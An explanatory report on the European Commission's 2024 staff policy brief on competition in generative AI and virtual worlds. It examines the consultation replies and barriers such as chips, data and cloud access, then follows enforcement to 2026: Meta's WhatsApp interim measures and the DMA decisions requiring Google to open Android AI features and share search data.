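# The European Commission's September 2024 policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds

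## January to September 2024: the consultation and the law behind it

In September 2024 the European Commission published a 13-page policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds. The Commission is the European Union's executive body, and it enforces EU competition law through its Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition). *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), written by three DG Competition officials, describes the obstacles that new firms may face in these markets and sketches how the department could assess business practices, partnerships and takeovers there under existing law.

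The European Commission's *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, the document that opened the project, gives the reasons for looking so early. Digital markets often have network effects, meaning that a service gains value as more people use it, so the largest one keeps growing. Users may also stick to a single provider. Such a market can "tip" towards one firm, and in the Commission's experience, harmful conduct is then hard to put right.

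Kowalski and colleagues use "generative AI" to mean neural networks that produce text, images and other content by predicting which pieces of data typically appear together. They use the term "foundation model" throughout but never define it. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Response to the European Commission's call for contributions* (2024) defines it as a model, typically trained on large amounts of data, that developers can adapt to a wide range of operations. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is an application that runs on a foundation model. The brief describes virtual worlds as persistent, immersive environments that blend the physical and the digital in real time. People play, meet and shop in them, and a manufacturer can use one to run a "digital twin", a virtual copy of an engine or a factory that helps predict where the real one will fail.

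The three officials defined the generative AI sector broadly, including chips, cloud computing, data licensing and the hiring of AI specialists as well as chatbots, office software and phone assistants. They left out the use of algorithms to fix prices in other markets, a topic that often comes up in this area.

### Four legal tools

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms. Two competing AI developers could breach it by exchanging commercially sensitive information or agreeing not to hire each other's engineers. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, though holding one is lawful. Kowalski and colleagues give the example of a dominant company, active in both cloud computing and AI, that shuts out rival AI developers by refusing them cloud access. They write that under either article the Commission should also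 consider concrete efficiency gains, for instance when two partners combine skills to make a product that would otherwise not exist.

Merger control applies to a "concentration", a lasting change in who controls a business or part of one. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner in charge of competition, explained in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024) that a partnership counts as a concentration only if one partner gains a controlling influence over the other. A very large investment can therefore fall outside the rules. In a joint submission with seven other civil society groups, the AI Now Institute (2024) complained that this test of "decisive influence" sets a high bar, typically majority ownership, even though a minority stake can also harm competition.

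Whether the parties must notify a deal also depends on the size of the firms involved, which EU law measures by turnover, or sales. The parties work out for themselves whether they meet the thresholds. A start-up with a promising model and hardly any sales can fall below them, and Vestager acknowledged that valuable young technology companies typically do. When the Commission reviews a merger, it must show that the deal is likely to harm competition.

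The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes obligations in advance, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first. The Commission designates as "gatekeepers" certain large companies whose platforms businesses depend on to reach users. Each gatekeeper must then follow fixed rules for its "core platform services", such as a search engine, an operating system or a social network. The rules cover matters such as data portability and how a platform treats its own products. In 2024 the list of core platform services included cloud computing but not foundation models. Kowalski and colleagues saw two ways in which the DMA could still reach generative AI: an AI company might itself offer a listed service and qualify as a gatekeeper, or a gatekeeper might build AI into a service that the Commission had already designated. The DMA does not cover firms without a designation or conduct that its obligations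 do not mention, but the Commission can still apply the treaty articles in those cases.

### The calls for contributions

On 9 January 2024 the Commission opened two calls for contributions, one on generative AI and one on virtual worlds, with a deadline of 11 March. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), alongside the consultation it sent requests for information to several large digital companies, began looking into agreements between such companies and AI developers, and was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger.

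The calls listed ten questions on virtual worlds and twelve on generative AI "for orientation only". On generative AI, the European Commission asked which inputs a developer needs, what keeps newcomers out, whether open-source models compete effectively with proprietary ones, whether companies present at several levels of the supply chain have an advantage, and why large companies invest in small developers. It ended both lists by asking whether EU competition concepts and investigation methods needed to change.

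DG Competition received around 120 replies on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. Companies and business representatives sent most of the replies on generative AI, and the rest came from academics, policy groups, public authorities, civil society and law firms.

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in over 100 countries, warned that "premature or disproportionate regulatory interventions" could impede both innovation and competition. It saw "no material barriers" to obtaining data, computing power, capital or expertise. Its main evidence was the number of new firms, including Adept, Inflection and Mistral, which were all less than two years old. It considered Articles 101 and 102 and the merger rules flexible enough, and said enforcers could develop new theories of harm (explanations of how a practice or deal damages competition) without new legislation.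 But in the same reply it conceded that access to data and computing capacity is more concentrated, that the money and expertise required could keep newcomers out of chips and cloud computing, and that small firms need affordable access on non-discriminatory terms.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, went further. Its *Comments to the European Commission's Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds* argued that enforcement should rest on specific evidence of harm to consumers, and that vertical integration often brings benefits of scale. To argue that computing power was no barrier, it estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost under fifty million dollars, based on 25,000 Nvidia chips running for about 2,300 hours at less than a dollar per chip-hour. That is 57.5 million chip-hours, so the total stays under fifty million dollars only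 if each chip-hour costs less than about 87 cents. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the model for customers.

The eight civil society groups argued the opposite, partly on the basis of running costs, and called for "early and robust intervention". The AI Now Institute and its co-signatories wrote that hosting a model at reasonable scale takes either a large reserve of capital or a preferential deal with a cloud provider, and that the leading cloud providers also sell their own AI. A start-up that relies on such a partner has reason not to compete with it too hard. The groups thought that enforcement after the event would come too late, because the same companies had already grown powerful in older digital markets while regulators hesitated.

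Their demands followed from this. They wanted a tool for investigating and correcting a whole market, like those in Germany and the United Kingdom. Articles 101 and 102, by contrast, require a case against particular firms. They wanted the Commission to designate the dominant cloud providers under the DMA and to examine whether foundation models belonged on its list of core platform services. They also wanted merger control to cover minority stakes. Finally, they asked the EU to reverse the burden of proof for takeovers by dominant firms, so that the buyer would have to show that the deal was harmless.

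The two camps often cited the same companies. The Chamber of Commerce described OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as start-ups whose entry large investors had enabled or sped up, while the civil society groups said they had accepted "lopsided partnerships" because they had no other way to get computing power. The dispute was over how freely these firms could act. Counting new firms cannot settle that, and outsiders could not read most of the contracts. The Chamber's reply, dated 11 March, also cited Inflection, but that example was weakened on 19 March, when news broke that Microsoft was hiring away most of the company's staff.

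Microsoft told the Commission that only Google was strong and independent at every level "from chips to a thriving mobile app store", and that everyone else had to rely on partnerships. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft singles out Google's competitive edge in generative AI* (2024) reported that Microsoft pointed to the estimated 14 billion videos on YouTube, which Google could use and other AI developers could not. Google responded by referring to companies with a long history of locking in customers. Microsoft's argument also defended its own deal with OpenAI, which the Commission was then examining, though that does not make the point about YouTube wrong.

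The call for patience was easier to defend for virtual worlds, because there was less of a market to regulate. ITIF noted that the three leading makers of virtual reality headsets had sold 20.3 million units worldwide between 2016 and 2021, while Apple sold more than ten times as many iPhones in a single year. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, found in *Europe's way into virtual worlds* that no single company dominated every level of the technology. Other contributors already saw risks, and several asked the EU to widen the DMA and lower its thresholds.

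### The workshop and the joint statement

DG Competition brought some respondents together on 28 June 2024. According to *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden, Vestager said there that the Commission had sent formal antitrust requests for information to several large technology companies in March. It had read the answers and was sending follow-up questions, including some about exclusivity clauses in agreements with start-ups. It had also asked about deals to pre-install small foundation models on devices. Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, reported that a number of contributors wanted regulation neither too early nor too late, which gives an enforcer little guidance.

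The panel on generative AI agreed that start-ups need partnerships and that heavy enforcement might deter large companies from forming them. Two of the four panellists were lawyers for Google and for Mistral, a French developer in which Microsoft had invested, so the panel's agreement carries limited weight. Vestager similarly called such partnerships generally good for competition, but she wanted to keep watching them because they can entrench a strong company's position.

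A month later, on 23 July, the Commission issued a joint statement with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned that a few companies might control the key inputs, that firms already powerful in digital markets might extend that power into AI, and that firms might use partnerships to neutralise rivals. They favoured fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different products to work together) and choice. They also promised to scrutinise any claim that interoperability harms privacy or security. The statement created no common procedure. The agencies had different legal powers, and their decisions were to remain "sovereign and independent".

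### The status of the brief

The brief came out on 19 September, together with the submissions and a recording of the workshop. A disclaimer on its first page makes the three officials solely responsible for its content. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), staff wrote the text and it does not represent a Commission position. The brief is therefore not binding, and the Commission can take a different view in an actual case. Kowalski and colleagues confined their analysis to existing law and did not propose the new investigation tool or the reversed burden of proof that the civil society groups had requested.

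Companies nevertheless had reason to read the brief closely, because the officials disclosed what their department was working on. It was examining whether Google's agreements with phone makers such as Samsung to pre-install its small model Gemini Nano made it harder for other models to reach those phones. It was also watching partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, and had preliminary investigations open into the markets for cloud computing and specialised chips. On one deal, the brief reports the position of the Commission itself and not just staff opinion. The Commission regarded Microsoft's agreements with Inflection as a concentration, and the brief cites a Commission press release from the day before. In her speech of 30 September, Vestager recommended the brief as "an interesting read" and listed many of the same risks herself, which gave it some political backing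 but did not make it policy.

For the part on generative AI, the officials drew on the consultation replies, interviews, the department's own market investigations, and exchanges with the French, Hungarian, Portuguese and UK competition authorities and the US Federal Trade Commission. This part is better informed than a summary of the replies would be, but it is harder to check because readers can see only the published submissions, not the companies' answers to formal requests for information. The footnotes mostly cite all the responses to a question together, so readers often cannot tell how many respondents raised a concern. For virtual worlds, the officials named only the replies and the workshop as their sources, so that part largely reports what "stakeholders" think.

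## September 2024: the barriers to entry that the brief found

Kowalski and colleagues named five things that a developer of generative AI needs: data, specialised chips, computing infrastructure, cloud capacity and technical expertise. They called each a "potential" barrier to entry, a barrier being a cost or obstacle that can keep new firms out of a market. They wrote that whether each one actually keeps firms out depends on the economic context. Much of their information came from firms that buy or sell these inputs and so have an interest in the findings, since a start-up has reason to describe computing power as unaffordable and a cloud provider has reason to deny it.

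The officials did not rank the five barriers. Küsters and Kullas (2026), researchers at the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, have since assessed the market layer by layer in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*. They consider computing power the worst bottleneck and training data a moderate concern. They found that foundation models were much more open to competition than they had expected in March 2024.

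### Data

A developer first trains a foundation model on a very large body of text, images or other material, a phase called pre-training. Public data had worked well for this, but it was unclear how copyright law applied to it. EU law permits text and data mining for scientific research, and for other purposes unless rights holders opt out.

Large companies were buying licences from publishers and news outlets. Kowalski and colleagues thought the prices were high enough to keep start-ups out unless a large platform funded them, but they did not give any licence prices. They also reported a general view that synthetic data, which language models generate, cannot fully replace real data.

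Some prices have become public since the brief. Küsters and Kullas cite press reports that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and that OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's own technology. A leading developer can afford such sums, but a small one would struggle to pay for even a few such deals.

Lawsuits have added to the cost. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars per work, to settle a copyright claim. Anthropic was by then a large company with paying customers, but a newcomer that has to license everything from the start must pay before it has any customers. The legal uncertainty has also hurt established firms. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them, and that the exceptions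 for text and data mining did not cover this.

Synthetic data has become more useful than the officials' wording might suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 600,000 synthetic reasoning examples to fine-tune its R1 model. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already been pre-trained, so this does not contradict the view that developers still need real data. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. This requires carefully built tasks more than additional web data. Küsters and Kullas concluded that concerns about data had risen only modestly.

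### Chips and cloud capacity

At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly 12 months for an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that the wait had since fallen to three to four months and that one chip cost up to 30,000 or 40,000 dollars. They took these figures from the technology site Tom's Hardware, but their figure for the wait was out of date. An article of 10 April 2024, which they cite in a footnote, had already put it at 8 to 12 weeks.

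The difference is only a month or so, but it shows how quickly press figures go out of date in this market. The same footnote includes a headline that prices AMD's competing chip, the MI300X, at 10,000 to 15,000 dollars, but the officials left this cheaper alternative out of their text. They also left out that much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform, which is a reason buyers might still prefer Nvidia. Küsters and Kullas note that moving away from CUDA takes substantial re-engineering.

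The barrier for a newcomer is the amount of computation it needs to keep up, and the price of a chip is a poor measure of that. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as the company's leading chip of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

A start-up buying 10,000 H100s at the brief's prices would pay 300 to 400 million dollars for the chips, before buildings, networking and electricity. In September 2024, those chips would have given it a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months. At that pace, 10,000 H100s would amount to less than one per cent of it by December 2026. Spending has grown similarly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Anthropic's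 computing bill at 433 million dollars for all of 2023 and nearly 10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

A start-up can also rent chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a one-year H100 contract at 1.70 dollars per chip-hour in October 2025 and 2.35 dollars in March 2026. The yearly rent for the same 10,000 chips would have risen from about 149 million to 206 million dollars. SemiAnalysis' price history puts one-year contracts at 2.15 to 2.45 dollars in the third quarter of 2024, when the brief came out, and at 2.10 to 2.70 dollars in April 2026. Rents had fallen in between, but by April 2026 they were back to about the same level, even though the H100 dated from 2022 and Nvidia had since released its faster Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a stake in this market, though it surveys more than a hundred participants and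 checks their answers against actual deals.

 

The supply of AI computing capacity kept growing fast, but demand grew faster. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, chip production was the tightest constraint on AI companies in 2026, whereas in the previous two years they had lacked electricity more often than chips.

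Total chip capacity does not show who can get the chips. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cited SemiAnalysis as reporting that the big laboratories and cloud companies had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. Rentals of under three years nearly stopped for most of 2026, which shut out newer laboratories. This is stronger evidence of a barrier than any price in the brief, because a newcomer with money could still fail to find chips.

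The shortage had begun to ease by the end of the year. Contract prices for two of Nvidia's top chips fell by 10 per cent in November, and buyers could reserve up to 20,000 chips for February 2027. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that relays market reports, SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters from around 15 dollars per chip-hour to between 10 and 12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, as saying that only deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an interest in high rents, but if the account is right, the lower prices help firms that run or adapt models more than those that want to train a leading one.

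Nvidia has a strong hold on the AI chip market, though estimates of its share differ. Küsters and Kullas put it at 80 to 92 per cent, but the article they cite for the higher figure is about graphics cards for PCs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provided over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google's own chips are the main alternative, but a newcomer that uses them still depends on a large rival.

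### Skilled staff

Kowalski and colleagues reported a general scarcity of AI experts. Start-ups can offer employees shares, but some respondents said they could not match the salaries and conditions at large firms, especially American ones. The consultation did not indicate that non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival, were widespread, and the officials thought the job market was lively.

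The free movement of staff between companies helps newcomers but also puts them at risk. An engineer can leave a large company to found a start-up, and a large company can hire most of a start-up's team, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, which Küsters and Kullas take as a sign that well-funded European firms can attract top researchers. They still consider talent scarce and concentrated in a few US cities. The officials offered no figures on pay or staff turnover, so their evidence is weakest for this barrier.

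### Running costs, feedback and switching

Most digital services can take on another user at almost no cost, but a generative AI model needs computing power for every answer, so its costs rise with use. Kowalski and colleagues argued that these costs, on top of the cost of pre-training, strongly favour large companies.

Küsters and Kullas cite Stanford University's finding that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. But customers want better answers than GPT-3.5's, and CNAS found that growing demand had outweighed the gains in efficiency.

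User feedback may also favour the most widely used model. Repeating pre-training to keep adding new data takes too much time and money, but a developer can still learn from users' corrections and the files they upload. A model with more users could therefore become more accurate and attract more users. Plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to other services, could have a similar effect. Respondents were unsure how strong these effects would be.

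So far the barriers have not been strong enough to protect the early leader. Küsters and Kullas describe how OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated comparisons in March 2024 but had several equals by November 2025. They cite an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic's Claude had 42 per cent of the market for code generation, against 21 per cent for OpenAI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve caution. The successful challengers also had wealthy backers, so it is unclear how a small firm would have fared.

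Küsters and Kullas see a newer risk in personalisation. A chatbot that remembers a user's conversations becomes more useful to that person, who cannot take this history to a competitor. This discourages the user from switching, even if the competitor's model is better. They suggest that dominant providers might have to let users export the history.

Cloud customers face obstacles to switching providers. Providers give start-ups credits to spend on their services, and offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A customer that moves elsewhere gives these up. It may also find that its data and software do not work on the new system, or that a licence makes them more expensive to run there. The officials had stronger evidence for these obstacles than for most of the other barriers they listed, because the French and UK authorities had studied the cloud market in detail.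 They expected the EU's Data Act to make switching easier.

### What lowers the barriers

Newcomers can avoid the cost of pre-training by building on open models. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that others can run and adapt it. Some also publish the source code and training data. Kowalski and colleagues expected open models to promote innovation and choice, and the evidence since largely supports this. Küsters and Kullas report that the gap between open and closed models shrank from 8 to 1.7 per cent on some benchmarks within a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities.

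Customers may not use open models even when they are good. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which closed models handled 80 per cent of monthly use at six times the average price. Some users chose closed models even where an open model was both cheaper and better. OpenRouter covers only about one per cent of the market, but the finding suggests that brand and habit can protect an established company after the technical gap has narrowed.

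The officials also saw promise in small models that run on a phone without an internet connection. Until then, developers had mostly improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data. Cheaper training has opened another route. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, not including the research before it.

Public supercomputers could help firms that cannot afford their own. By September 2024 a European partnership, EuroHPC, had deployed eight, and a ninth, Jupiter, was under construction in Germany. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that start-ups could use such machines to train and adapt models, but did not say how many had. For comparison, CNAS calculated that large technology companies were investing about 23,000 dollars in AI for every dollar that the US Congress gave to a public computing programme for researchers.

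The officials' last suggestion was targeted interoperability standards, which would let customers combine one company's model with another's cloud service or application. They wanted the standards to preserve the incentive to invest, but they did not say which products the standards should cover first.

### Virtual worlds

Kowalski and colleagues divided virtual worlds into three layers. The first is enabling technologies, including headsets, fast networks, chips and cloud computing. The second is the platforms where people build and enter the worlds, such as Meta Horizon for consumers and Nvidia's Omniverse for industry. The third is the services that companies offer on these platforms, from virtual classrooms to shops that show how a sofa would look in the buyer's home. Meta, Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft all work in more than one layer, and could use their control of a headset or an app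 store to influence the other layers.

Network effects are easier to see in virtual worlds than in generative AI. Users attract service providers, which attract more users. A small platform may struggle to get enough services, especially if developers need a different toolkit for each platform.

A player who leaves a platform may also lose virtual goods, and a manufacturer may lose the digital twin of a factory. Many respondents therefore wanted open standards that would let people move avatars, purchases and digital twins between platforms. Defenders of closed systems replied that such systems could offer better security and a more tailored experience. The brief took neither side and called for a balance that would not harm innovation.

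Some contributors feared that large companies would buy up promising start-ups, or that their presence alone would create "kill zones" where nobody else would invest. The brief included no market shares or investment figures to test these fears. It reported that DG Competition was monitoring virtual worlds, but the only preliminary investigations it mentioned were into inputs such as cloud computing and chips.

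## September 2024 to December 2026: access to phones, apps, data and cloud

Before the Commission can act against an AI company under Article 102, it must define a market and show that the company dominates it. Kowalski and colleagues offered starting points for both steps, which an investigation would have to test.

### Measuring a market that earns little

The policy brief separated upstream markets, where AI developers buy training data, cloud capacity and engineers' work, from downstream markets, where they sell foundation models. The market for foundation models may divide further, since a model for consumers may not compete with one for businesses, and a small model on a phone may not compete with a large one in a data centre.

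Competition authorities often measure a company's market share by its sales. The officials thought this could mislead, because many developers did not yet charge fully for their models. A company that gives its chatbot away has few sales however many people use it. They suggested four kinds of substitute:

- activity, such as the number of users or of tokens (the small units of data that a model processes)
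- the cost and power of the processing capacity that a model uses to produce answers
- purchases or downloads
- calls to the model's API, the interface through which other software uses it

These measures can identify different market leaders. Suppose, for example, that a market has two models, Alder and Birch. Alder is a free chatbot for consumers. Birch writes software for companies, and its developer also publishes the weights.

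| Measure | Alder | Birch | Alder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 40 million | 2 million | 95% |
| Processing capacity in use | 60 megawatts | 40 megawatts | 60% |
| Tokens per day | 120 billion | 300 billion | 29% |
| Revenue per day | €1 million | €3 million | 25% |
| API calls per day | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |
| Downloads | 0 | 500,000 | 0% |

EU courts generally treat a lasting market share of 50 per cent or more as evidence of dominance, so the choice of measure could decide a case. The officials did not say which measure they preferred. Measuring by processing capacity would understate the strength of a model that gives equally good answers with half the computation. Measuring by downloads would count a single hobbyist the same as a company that uses the model to serve a million customers.

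The officials also warned that a company selling many connected products may be stronger than its share of one market suggests. When the Commission blocked Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli in 2023, it considered customers' tendency to stay with a default and use only one provider. The officials expected such habits to matter for AI too.

### Five risks

Kowalski and colleagues then listed five ways competition might suffer. A large company might reserve important inputs for itself or a favoured partner. For example, it could buy exclusive rights to the best data in a specialised field, so that nobody else could train a good model for that field.

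A company might also use its power to favour its own AI products downstream. In one of the officials' hypothetical examples, the owner of a marketplace for AI models displays its own model above the others, which is called self-preferencing. In another, a company makes people take its search engine together with its AI model, which is called tying.

The brief warns that rival companies might weaken competition by agreeing not to hire each other's engineers or by fixing wages. The risk of anticompetitive agreements is also relevant to the September 2026 dispute over AI companies agreeing to slow development. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. Companies with a safety motive could still argue for an exemption, but would have to show, among other things, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

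The officials' fourth concern was margin squeeze, which can arise when a company sells an input to its own competitors. Suppose a cloud provider sells an AI service to the public for 10 euros and charges rival developers 8 euros for the computing needed to offer the same service. A rival that matches that price and has 3 euros of other costs loses 1 euro on every sale, even if the provider's own AI business has the same other costs.

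Finally, a company might buy a young rival to stop it from becoming a threat. This is called a "killer acquisition". Economists call it a "reverse killer acquisition" when the buyer drops its own competing project instead of the rival's.

### Gemini Nano and the Android precedent

The brief was most specific about the inquiry into Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU antitrust regulators want to know if Google and Samsung's chatbot deal*, that the Commission had asked companies in the industry whether Google's multi-year agreement with Samsung, which put Gemini Nano on Galaxy S24 phones, hindered rival chatbots. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a formal case, although the Commission returned to Gemini Nano in 2026 through the DMA.

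A formal case would probably have drawn on *Google Android*, which Kowalski and colleagues considered a suitable reference for generative AI. In 2018 the Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros for its terms with phone makers. A maker that wanted Google's app store had to pre-install Google Search and Chrome. To get the search app and the store, it also had to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google shared advertising revenue with makers and mobile networks that agreed not to pre-install a rival search service on certain devices.

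The EU's General Court rejected part of the finding on revenue sharing and cut the fine to 4.125 billion euros. The Court of Justice upheld that result on 2 July 2026. Its press release on the judgment, *Google Android* (2026), confirms that the General Court was entitled to find a "status quo bias" in favour of pre-installed apps. Google had not shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained why people kept using these apps.

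The court also held that the Commission need not always prove that a practice could shut out a rival as efficient as the dominant company. This makes it easier to protect newcomers, which rarely start out with costs as low as an established company's. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, expect the judgment to make abuse easier to prove.

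The Google Android case would not settle a case about Gemini Nano. Phone makers needed Google's app store and could get it only by also taking the search app, but the brief reports no such condition for Gemini Nano. A model that other apps use in the background also differs from a search app that people open themselves. The Commission would still have to show that having Google's model on a phone made it harder for rival models to get onto phones.

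### Meta and WhatsApp

The Commission went further against Meta. Companies used to offer AI assistants on WhatsApp through the interface Meta provides for businesses such as travel agents. These included ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning rival general-purpose assistants from the interface. From 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, was left.

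The Commission opened an abuse-of-dominance investigation into Meta in December 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026), it sent Meta a statement of objections in February 2026, and on 4 March Meta let AI rivals return to WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban in practice and sent further objections in April. On 9 June it ordered interim measures to protect competition while the investigation continues.

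Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as competition commissioner, presented the order. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) dates the original objections to 6 March. She also says they prompted the change of policy, which came before that date, so February is more plausible.

At this stage, the Commission only had to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. EUbusiness reports that the Commission found WhatsApp had apparently dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had apparently abused that position by closing off infrastructure it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The Commission considered the harm urgent because the market for AI assistants was young and smaller companies could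 still challenge large ones.

Meta had argued that chatbots strained a system it had not designed for them, and that people could reach AI assistants in many other ways, such as through app stores, websites and their phones' operating systems. Ribera replied that Meta had given "no convincing justification" and that the order only required Meta to return to its earlier practice.

Technical strain might justify a fee that covers its cost, but according to the Commission, rivals could not pay Meta's fee and stay in business. Meta's argument that rivals can reach users in other ways is stronger. A well-known assistant such as ChatGPT can attract users to its own app, so losing WhatsApp probably hurts it less than it would hurt a small, little-known start-up. The main investigation will need to establish how far competition depends on WhatsApp.

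The order gave Meta five working days to restore access free of charge, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had last used this power in 2019. Ribera said the Commission would use it again in similar circumstances, because a market can tip towards one company before an ordinary investigation ends. She added that half of the complainants were American AI companies, to counter the charge of protectionism.

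The case closely matches the brief's concern about large companies favouring their own AI downstream, including by refusing to supply rivals. Ribera did not mention the brief in her remarks, and Meta announced its ban more than a year after the brief came out. The Commission also did not need the brief's substitute measures of market share to establish Meta's dominance, because the market power it identified was in messaging.

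### The July 2026 decisions on Android and search data

The WhatsApp dispute also involved one of the gaps the officials had seen in the DMA. The DMA requires large messaging services to connect with rival messengers, but it has no specific rule on giving AI assistants access, and the Commission relied on Article 102. In Google's case, however, the Commission had already designated Android and Google Search, so the DMA could apply to their AI features, as the officials had foreseen.

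On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued two binding decisions that specify what Google must do for these services. This type of procedure does not allow fines. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the procedure clarifies how a company must comply and does not judge whether it has complied so far.

About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. Google's assistant, Gemini, could use many functions of these phones that other assistants could not. The Android page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to competitors free of charge and in an equally effective form. Users will be able to wake another assistant with a spoken phrase, as they do with "Hey Google". With their consent, that assistant will be able to read the screen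 and carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering food.

Two of the features involve models that run on the phone. Google must let competitors' apps use Gemini Nano with the same performance as its own apps. It must also let other developers install their own models and run them under the same conditions as Google's models. These requirements address part of the concern behind the 2024 inquiry. But phone makers may still pre-install apps and sell default positions, so the decision still allows an agreement like Samsung's.

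Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. It may restrict five sensitive features, including control of other apps, to companies that meet privacy and security standards. Both Google and independent bodies can certify that an app qualifies. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*, a legal commentary, found that the final decision let Google keep some of the control that the Commission's April draft would have removed.

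The other decision is about search data. Google Search has more than 90 per cent of the European market, and Google uses what people type and click to improve its results. The DMA already required Google to share this data, anonymised, with other search engines. According to the search-data page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's earlier offer removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly any competitor took it up.

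Chatbots that search the web now qualify for the data. They can use it to find and rank up-to-date sources for their answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The decision therefore helps developers with one important input, but not with getting text for pre-training.

The conditions also exclude the smallest newcomers. An applicant needs an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered a search service there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than 50 million euros. Applicants that qualify can receive the data for up to five years, at a price that normally covers Google's additional costs and a limited return on capital.

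To protect the people who typed the queries, Google must remove account names and internet addresses, and leave out queries that contain rare terms such as full names or bank account numbers. Each combination of location, device type and language in the data must apply to at least 1,000 users. Contracts forbid recipients from identifying anyone or linking the data to other datasets, and independent auditors check the recipients every year.

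Google rejected both decisions, arguing in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would receive powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide. It also objected that unfamiliar companies would see people's private searches without their knowledge or consent.

Google had tried to support its privacy argument with a test. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be* reported that Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google researcher, told Commission officials that the draft's protections could be undone in two hours. Google has a commercial reason to keep the data, but a successful attack would be a problem whatever Google's motive. The test concerned the draft, and the Commission says that it and Google ran several rounds of tests before the final version. The Commission can also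 reopen the decision if new tests reveal a weakness. Hirst (2026), in *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*, reported that Ribera told reporters consumers could be "absolutely reassured". That goes further than the Commission's own documents, which refer to reducing the remaining risk to an "insignificant level".

Google challenged both decisions at the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews covered the appeal on 29 September in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court agrees, Google must start sharing data in January 2027.

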